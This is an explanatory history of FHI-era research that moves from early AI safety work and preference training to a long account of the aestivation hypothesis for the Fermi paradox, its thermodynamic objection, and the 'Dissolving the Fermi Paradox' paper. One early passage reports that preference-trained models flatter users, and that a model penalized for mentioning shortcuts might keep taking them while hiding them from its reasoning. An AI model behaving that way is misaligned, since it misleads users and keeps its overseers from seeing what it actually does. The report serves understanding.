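FHI's other safety researchers were working on more theoretical questions. Leike, with John Aslanides and Marcus Hutter, released a paper on universal reinforcement learning, which studies agents that make fewer assumptions about their environment than most. Stuart Armstrong was writing about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, and about low-impact AI, which would do its job while changing as little else as possible. He was also working with Leike on how machines could learn human values. Eric Drexler was preparing a publication that described advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent with its own goals. It appeared in 2019 as *Reframing Superintelligence*. Sandberg considers it influential and thinks it anticipated much of what came with large language models.

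### Preference training since 2017

The method from OpenAI and DeepMind has had the largest effect of all this work. *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences*, a 2019 paper by Christiano, Amodei and others, applied it to language. People judged text instead of clips of robots, and the models learned to continue a passage in a positive or descriptive style and to summarize articles. Christiano's *Publications* lists further papers, from 2020 on summarizing and from 2021 on summarizing whole books. Leike moved to OpenAI, where he worked on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, according to the Foresight Institute's *Jan Leike*.

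By 2023, training on human preferences had become the main way to adapt language models before release, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The survey reports that models trained this way made things up, leaked private information, showed political bias and told users what they wanted to hear. Not all of these faults come from preference training, but the last is easy to trace to it, because a reward model predicts what people will approve of, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. People can also tell whether a robot has landed a backflip much more easily than whether a long answer is correct, so a model can get approval for an answer that only looks right.

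A model trained against an imperfect measure of its work may learn to game that measure, whether or not people supply the judgments. For example, if a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model might stop taking shortcuts, but it could avoid the penalty just as well by taking them without mentioning them.

Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, and by December 2021 he was at the Alignment Research Center, working on ways to align future machine learning systems with human interests. In an interview with Filan that month, he discussed how AI could become dangerous, what the bad scenarios might look like and which techniques might reduce the risk.

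## The hypothesis that civilizations are waiting for a colder universe

The quarter's other main publication was about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen an alien civilization although the universe seems to offer many chances for them to arise. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" Distance alone doesn't explain their absence. According to *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), a civilization capable of interstellar travel would need something like 1 to 100 million years to spread through the galaxy, whose disk is about 10 billion years old. A single civilization that started early would have had time to do this many times over.

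Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that alien civilizations spread long ago and then went dormant. Aestivation, the biological term for dormancy through a hot season, here means waiting until the universe is colder, when each joule of energy will allow far more computation. Ćirković was an astronomer in Belgrade, and all three had ties to FHI.

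The paper's dates conflict. The journal issue is dated November 2016, but the online manuscript is dated 10 May 2017. The economist Robin Hanson, who later co-wrote an objection to the paper, writes in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that it came out in April 2017 and reached the journal a few months later. The Future of Humanity Institute counted it among its publications for April to June, so the journal was probably running late.

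### Why a joule buys more in the cold

A computer has to use energy to erase information. Resetting a memory cell to 0, whatever it held before, removes one bit of entropy, or disorder, from the memory. The total entropy of the world cannot fall, so the computer has to add at least as much entropy to its surroundings, usually as heat. Under Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit when the surroundings are at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. The minimum energy is therefore proportional to the temperature, and halves when the temperature does.

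A reversible computer can avoid most of these erasures. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backward to its starting state, which in principle uses almost no energy. But errors accumulate in any memory over time, and correcting them means erasing bits, so even a perfectly designed civilization would have to use some energy.

Almost everywhere, the coldest surroundings available are the cosmic background radiation, the afterglow of the early universe, which is now at about 3 K. At that temperature, one joule erases about 3.5 × 10²² bits. The radiation cools as the universe expands, eventually falling below 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K, the temperature of a faint glow produced by the accelerating expansion. This glow keeps the sky from getting any colder. At that temperature, one joule would erase about 4 × 10⁵² bits, roughly 10³⁰ times as many as today.

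How long would a civilization have to wait? The background temperature falls as e^(−Ht), where H is the rate of expansion and t is time, so it reaches the final value after

t = (1/H) × ln(3 K / 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K)

The logarithm is about 69 and 1/H is roughly 14 to 17 billion years, so the wait is about a trillion years. The paper has H where it should be 1/H, but its figure of 1.4 trillion years is the right order of magnitude.

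The factor of 10³⁰ is an upper limit that no working civilization would reach. Computing gives off heat, and near the final temperature a civilization as wide as a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat of a single erasure. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, further cooling does not protect the memory, because quantum tunneling causes more errors than heat does. Sandberg and colleagues describe a "more realistic" system that runs at 10⁻⁸ K, a temperature the background reaches in around 270 billion years. Its gain over computing at 3 K is a factor of about 300 million. It would run for 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years, which may be longer than matter lasts. If protons decay after 10³³ years, the civilization has to use its energy faster, its own heat keeps it at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K, and the gain shrinks to about 400,000.

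A gain of 400,000 is still a good reason to wait, but some of the paper's more startling claims depend on the full gain of 10³⁰. One is that the mass of the Earth, used late, could power more computation than the whole observable universe burned today. At 10⁻⁸ K, the Earth would match only about 900 Suns burned today.

### What has to be true

The hypothesis requires that some civilizations matured long before ours and that they can spread over large volumes. Estimates of when planets formed make a head start of a billion years plausible. Armstrong and Sandberg had argued in 2013 that one solar system's resources would be enough to send self-replicating probes to a sizeable part of the visible universe. Nobody has built such a probe or knows how often intelligence arises. If either assumption is false, the Fermi paradox has a simpler answer that doesn't require dormant aliens.

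Coordination is a harder requirement. A group that started computing early would use up shared resources and probably be visible, so a civilization would have to restrain all its members for hundreds of billions of years. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a species unable to coordinate may well destroy itself before reaching the stars, and that the founders could build their decisions into the colonies before launch. They admit this is difficult to judge. By their figures, a message would take 326 million years to cross a supercluster, so colonies would have to keep the agreement with hardly any contact.

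A sleeping civilization must also be able to defend its territory. According to the paper, defenders can stockpile far more equipment at home than an attacker can ship between stars, and automatic guards with enough backups could last for eons. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg similarly said that distance favors defenders who keep moving, because an attacker many light years away can't know where they are. But he also said that planets are vulnerable because their positions are predictable. Much of what an aestivating civilization wants to protect is in planets and stars, which can't move out of the way.

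The guards also have to stop newcomers from, say, launching self-replicating probes, because not every civilization will choose to wait and a single exception would be enough to undermine the explanation. Participants in a forum discussion of *That is not dead which can eternal lie* asked why the guards would let humanity get this far when they could have destroyed it with a diverted meteor centuries ago. One answered that people can only ask the question in a world where that didn't happen. This explains why we observe no such attack, but not why the guards would be so lenient.

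A civilization might choose to wait because almost any goal, whether happiness, knowledge or art, benefits from more information processing. If it could switch itself off, it would experience the wait as an instant. It would also have little reason to discount the future once it had dealt with the risks to its survival. The weak point is the assumption that everything valuable comes from computation whose energy use depends on temperature. Sandberg and his co-authors acknowledge that the scenario fails if a civilization can turn energy into value in some other way.

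Finally, aestivation has to be nearly invisible, and apart from the physics, this seems to be the weakest part of the argument. A star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime, so a civilization that can convert matter completely into energy could let the stars burn instead of enclosing them in structures that astronomers would notice. But for a star like the Sun, 0.07% is about 230 times the mass of the Earth. A civilization willing to wait a trillion years for more computation would presumably want that energy too, especially since it could collect starlight now and still use the energy later. Forum commenters made much the same point about stray stars and dust.

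### What astronomers could look for

If civilizations are waiting, Sandberg and colleagues expect processes that permanently lose matter to be weaker than they would naturally be, because waiting is worthwhile only if the resources are still there at the end. Such processes include gas blowing out of galaxies and the heaviest stars collapsing into black holes, which takes about 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars. A civilization could prevent these collapses by seeding gas clouds with dust so that they form smaller stars, and astronomers would then see fewer bright blue stars than expected. Astronomers could also look for galaxy clusters that are more massive than standard cosmology predicts.

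Some possible interventions would be impossible to miss. Steering a galaxy away from a collision over a billion years would give off as much light as 500 trillion Suns. Astronomers see nothing like this, nor any sign that someone is towing galaxies together before the expansion of the universe separates them. The paper concludes that any aestivators nearby must either care only about their own galaxy or supercluster, or not mind losing contact with their distant colonies. That inference is reasonable, but a defender of the hypothesis could explain away the next failed search in the same way, by assuming that the aliens have more modest goals.

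### The objection from thermodynamics

Hanson wrote the objection with Jess Riedel, a physicist, and Charles Bennett of IBM, whose work on reversible computing the aestivation paper cites. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the paper measures the wrong resource. A computer that erases bits uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. Any system that has not reached equilibrium can absorb more entropy, and one bit of its negentropy erases one bit of memory, whatever the temperature of the sky.

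Heat flowing from a block of metal at 300 K to an identical block at 100 K can drive an engine. The engine can power a machine that erases memory and pushes the entropy into the colder block. If the engine wastes nothing, this continues until both blocks are at 200 K. Their total entropy has then risen by C ln(4/3), where C is the energy needed to warm one block by one kelvin. If C is one joule per kelvin, the machine can erase about 3 × 10²² bits. Landauer's principle still holds, with the cold block as the surroundings. The background radiation doesn't affect the result, so a civilization would gain nothing by leaving the blocks alone for a trillion years.

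The present universe is full of such differences, most obviously between hot stars and their surroundings. Bennett and colleagues trace the error to an unstated assumption that a civilization's stores can supply enormous amounts of energy but can't absorb entropy, so that entropy could only go into the background radiation. They summarized the original argument, and Sandberg confirmed that the summary was fair, but he and his co-authors did not endorse the mathematical model that Bennett and colleagues built from it.

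The same model shows when waiting does pay. Suppose that a civilization has used up every difference within its stores, so that they all have the same temperature T_R. The only difference left is the one between the stores and the sky, at temperature T. The number of bits it can still erase is

N = C/(k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

where C is now the heat capacity of the stores. With stores at 300 K and a sky at 3 K, the bracket comes to about 94. If the civilization waits until the sky is at 0.3 K, it comes to about 992, so waiting yields more than ten times as many erasures. A civilization that takes the 94 at once can't collect the rest later in small installments. Its stores are now as cold as the sky, and each further drop in temperature yields an amount proportional to the square of the drop. Collecting twice as often doubles the number of installments but cuts each one to a quarter.

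Even then, the civilization could build a large, insulated container around some of the background radiation and use it as another store. It could push entropy into the trapped radiation and recover the loss later, which it can't do with radiation that has escaped. It therefore needs to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has exhausted it. Until then it has good reason to expand and stay active, so the physics behind the hypothesis makes the silence harder to explain.

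The objection is convincing for the universe as it is now, but it has limits. Bennett and his co-authors do not dispute that a cold sky is valuable at the very end. Their argument also relies on nearly lossless machines, since any entropy that leaks into the sky at 3 K reduces the civilization's later bonus. Both sides treat the background radiation as an infinite sink, and Bennett and his co-authors acknowledge that the limited number of photons within reach might undermine their own conclusions as well as the ones they criticize. Hanson adds that slow computing saves negentropy, which is a reason to run slowly but also to start early.

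Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković do not seem to have published a reply or a revised version. Astronomers still mention the hypothesis, usually together with the objection. In *Slysh haloes*, Garrett (2026) proposes searching the cold outskirts of planetary systems for the waste heat of alien computers, and considers aestivation as a reason there might be nothing to find. He notes that Bennett and colleagues dispute the benefit of waiting, and that a sleeping civilization would still need equipment for monitoring, maintenance and computation.

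### Whether there is a paradox at all

When FHI announced the aestivation paper, it added that a forthcoming paper suggested "there may be no paradox to explain". *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord) appeared in June 2018 and argues that the puzzle comes from a mistake in how people reason about uncertainty.

The usual starting point is the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors:

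N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. f_l is the share of habitable planets that develop life, f_i is the share of planets with life that develop intelligence, and f_c is the share of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years for which they stay detectable. Most people who use the equation enter a single best guess for each term, as if they were certain of it.

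A simplified example shows how multiplying best guesses can mislead. Suppose that the chance of a civilization arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, and that each could be anything from 0 to 0.2 with equal probability. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. We should then expect 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we simulate many galaxies, drawing each factor at random from its range, 21% of them turn out empty, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny. The average is still 100 civilizations per galaxy because a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls it up.

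Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the real equation, once drawing each factor at random from other researchers' published guesses and once using their own ranges. Most of their ranges span only a few orders of magnitude, but they thought that current knowledge leaves the rate at which life originates uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude, since nobody knows how the necessary chemistry started or how much of a planet was suitable for it.

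| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| FHI's own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Most optimistic guesses for everything except the origin of life | 41% | 32% |
| FHI's own ranges, given that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The first three rows do not account for our having seen no aliens. On those figures an empty sky should not be surprising, even though the average N with FHI's own ranges is 27 million. The last row accounts for the silence in the strongest way. Failed searches for radio signals from nearby stars matter much less, raising the figures by only a few percentage points. The silence mostly lowers the estimate for the origin of life, the factor that was most uncertain to begin with. It is therefore weak evidence about how long civilizations last, and people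 who infer from it that humanity will soon die out are probably wrong.

One natural objection is that the result depends almost entirely on how wide a range is assumed for the rate at which life originates. Sandberg and his co-authors describe that rate with a bell curve centered on one event per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. About a third of such a curve lies below one event per 10²⁰ planets, so a high chance of being alone follows almost directly from the choice of curve. They had reasons for a wide range, and the published guesses, which are much less spread out, still give a 30% chance of an empty galaxy, which supports the main point. The 38% for the whole observable universe is less secure, since the published guesses give only 10%.

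The calculation also assumes that the factors are independent. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel had shown that enough correlation between them can affect arguments of this kind. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord tested two possible causes of such correlation, life spreading from planet to planet and gamma-ray bursts that sterilize whole regions, and found that neither changed the result much.

The 2018 paper does not rule out aestivation, but it removes most of the motive for proposing it. If dormant civilizations are undetectable, the silence is not evidence that they are absent, and the paper's estimate of the chance that we are alone in the galaxy stays at 52% instead of rising toward 99.6%.
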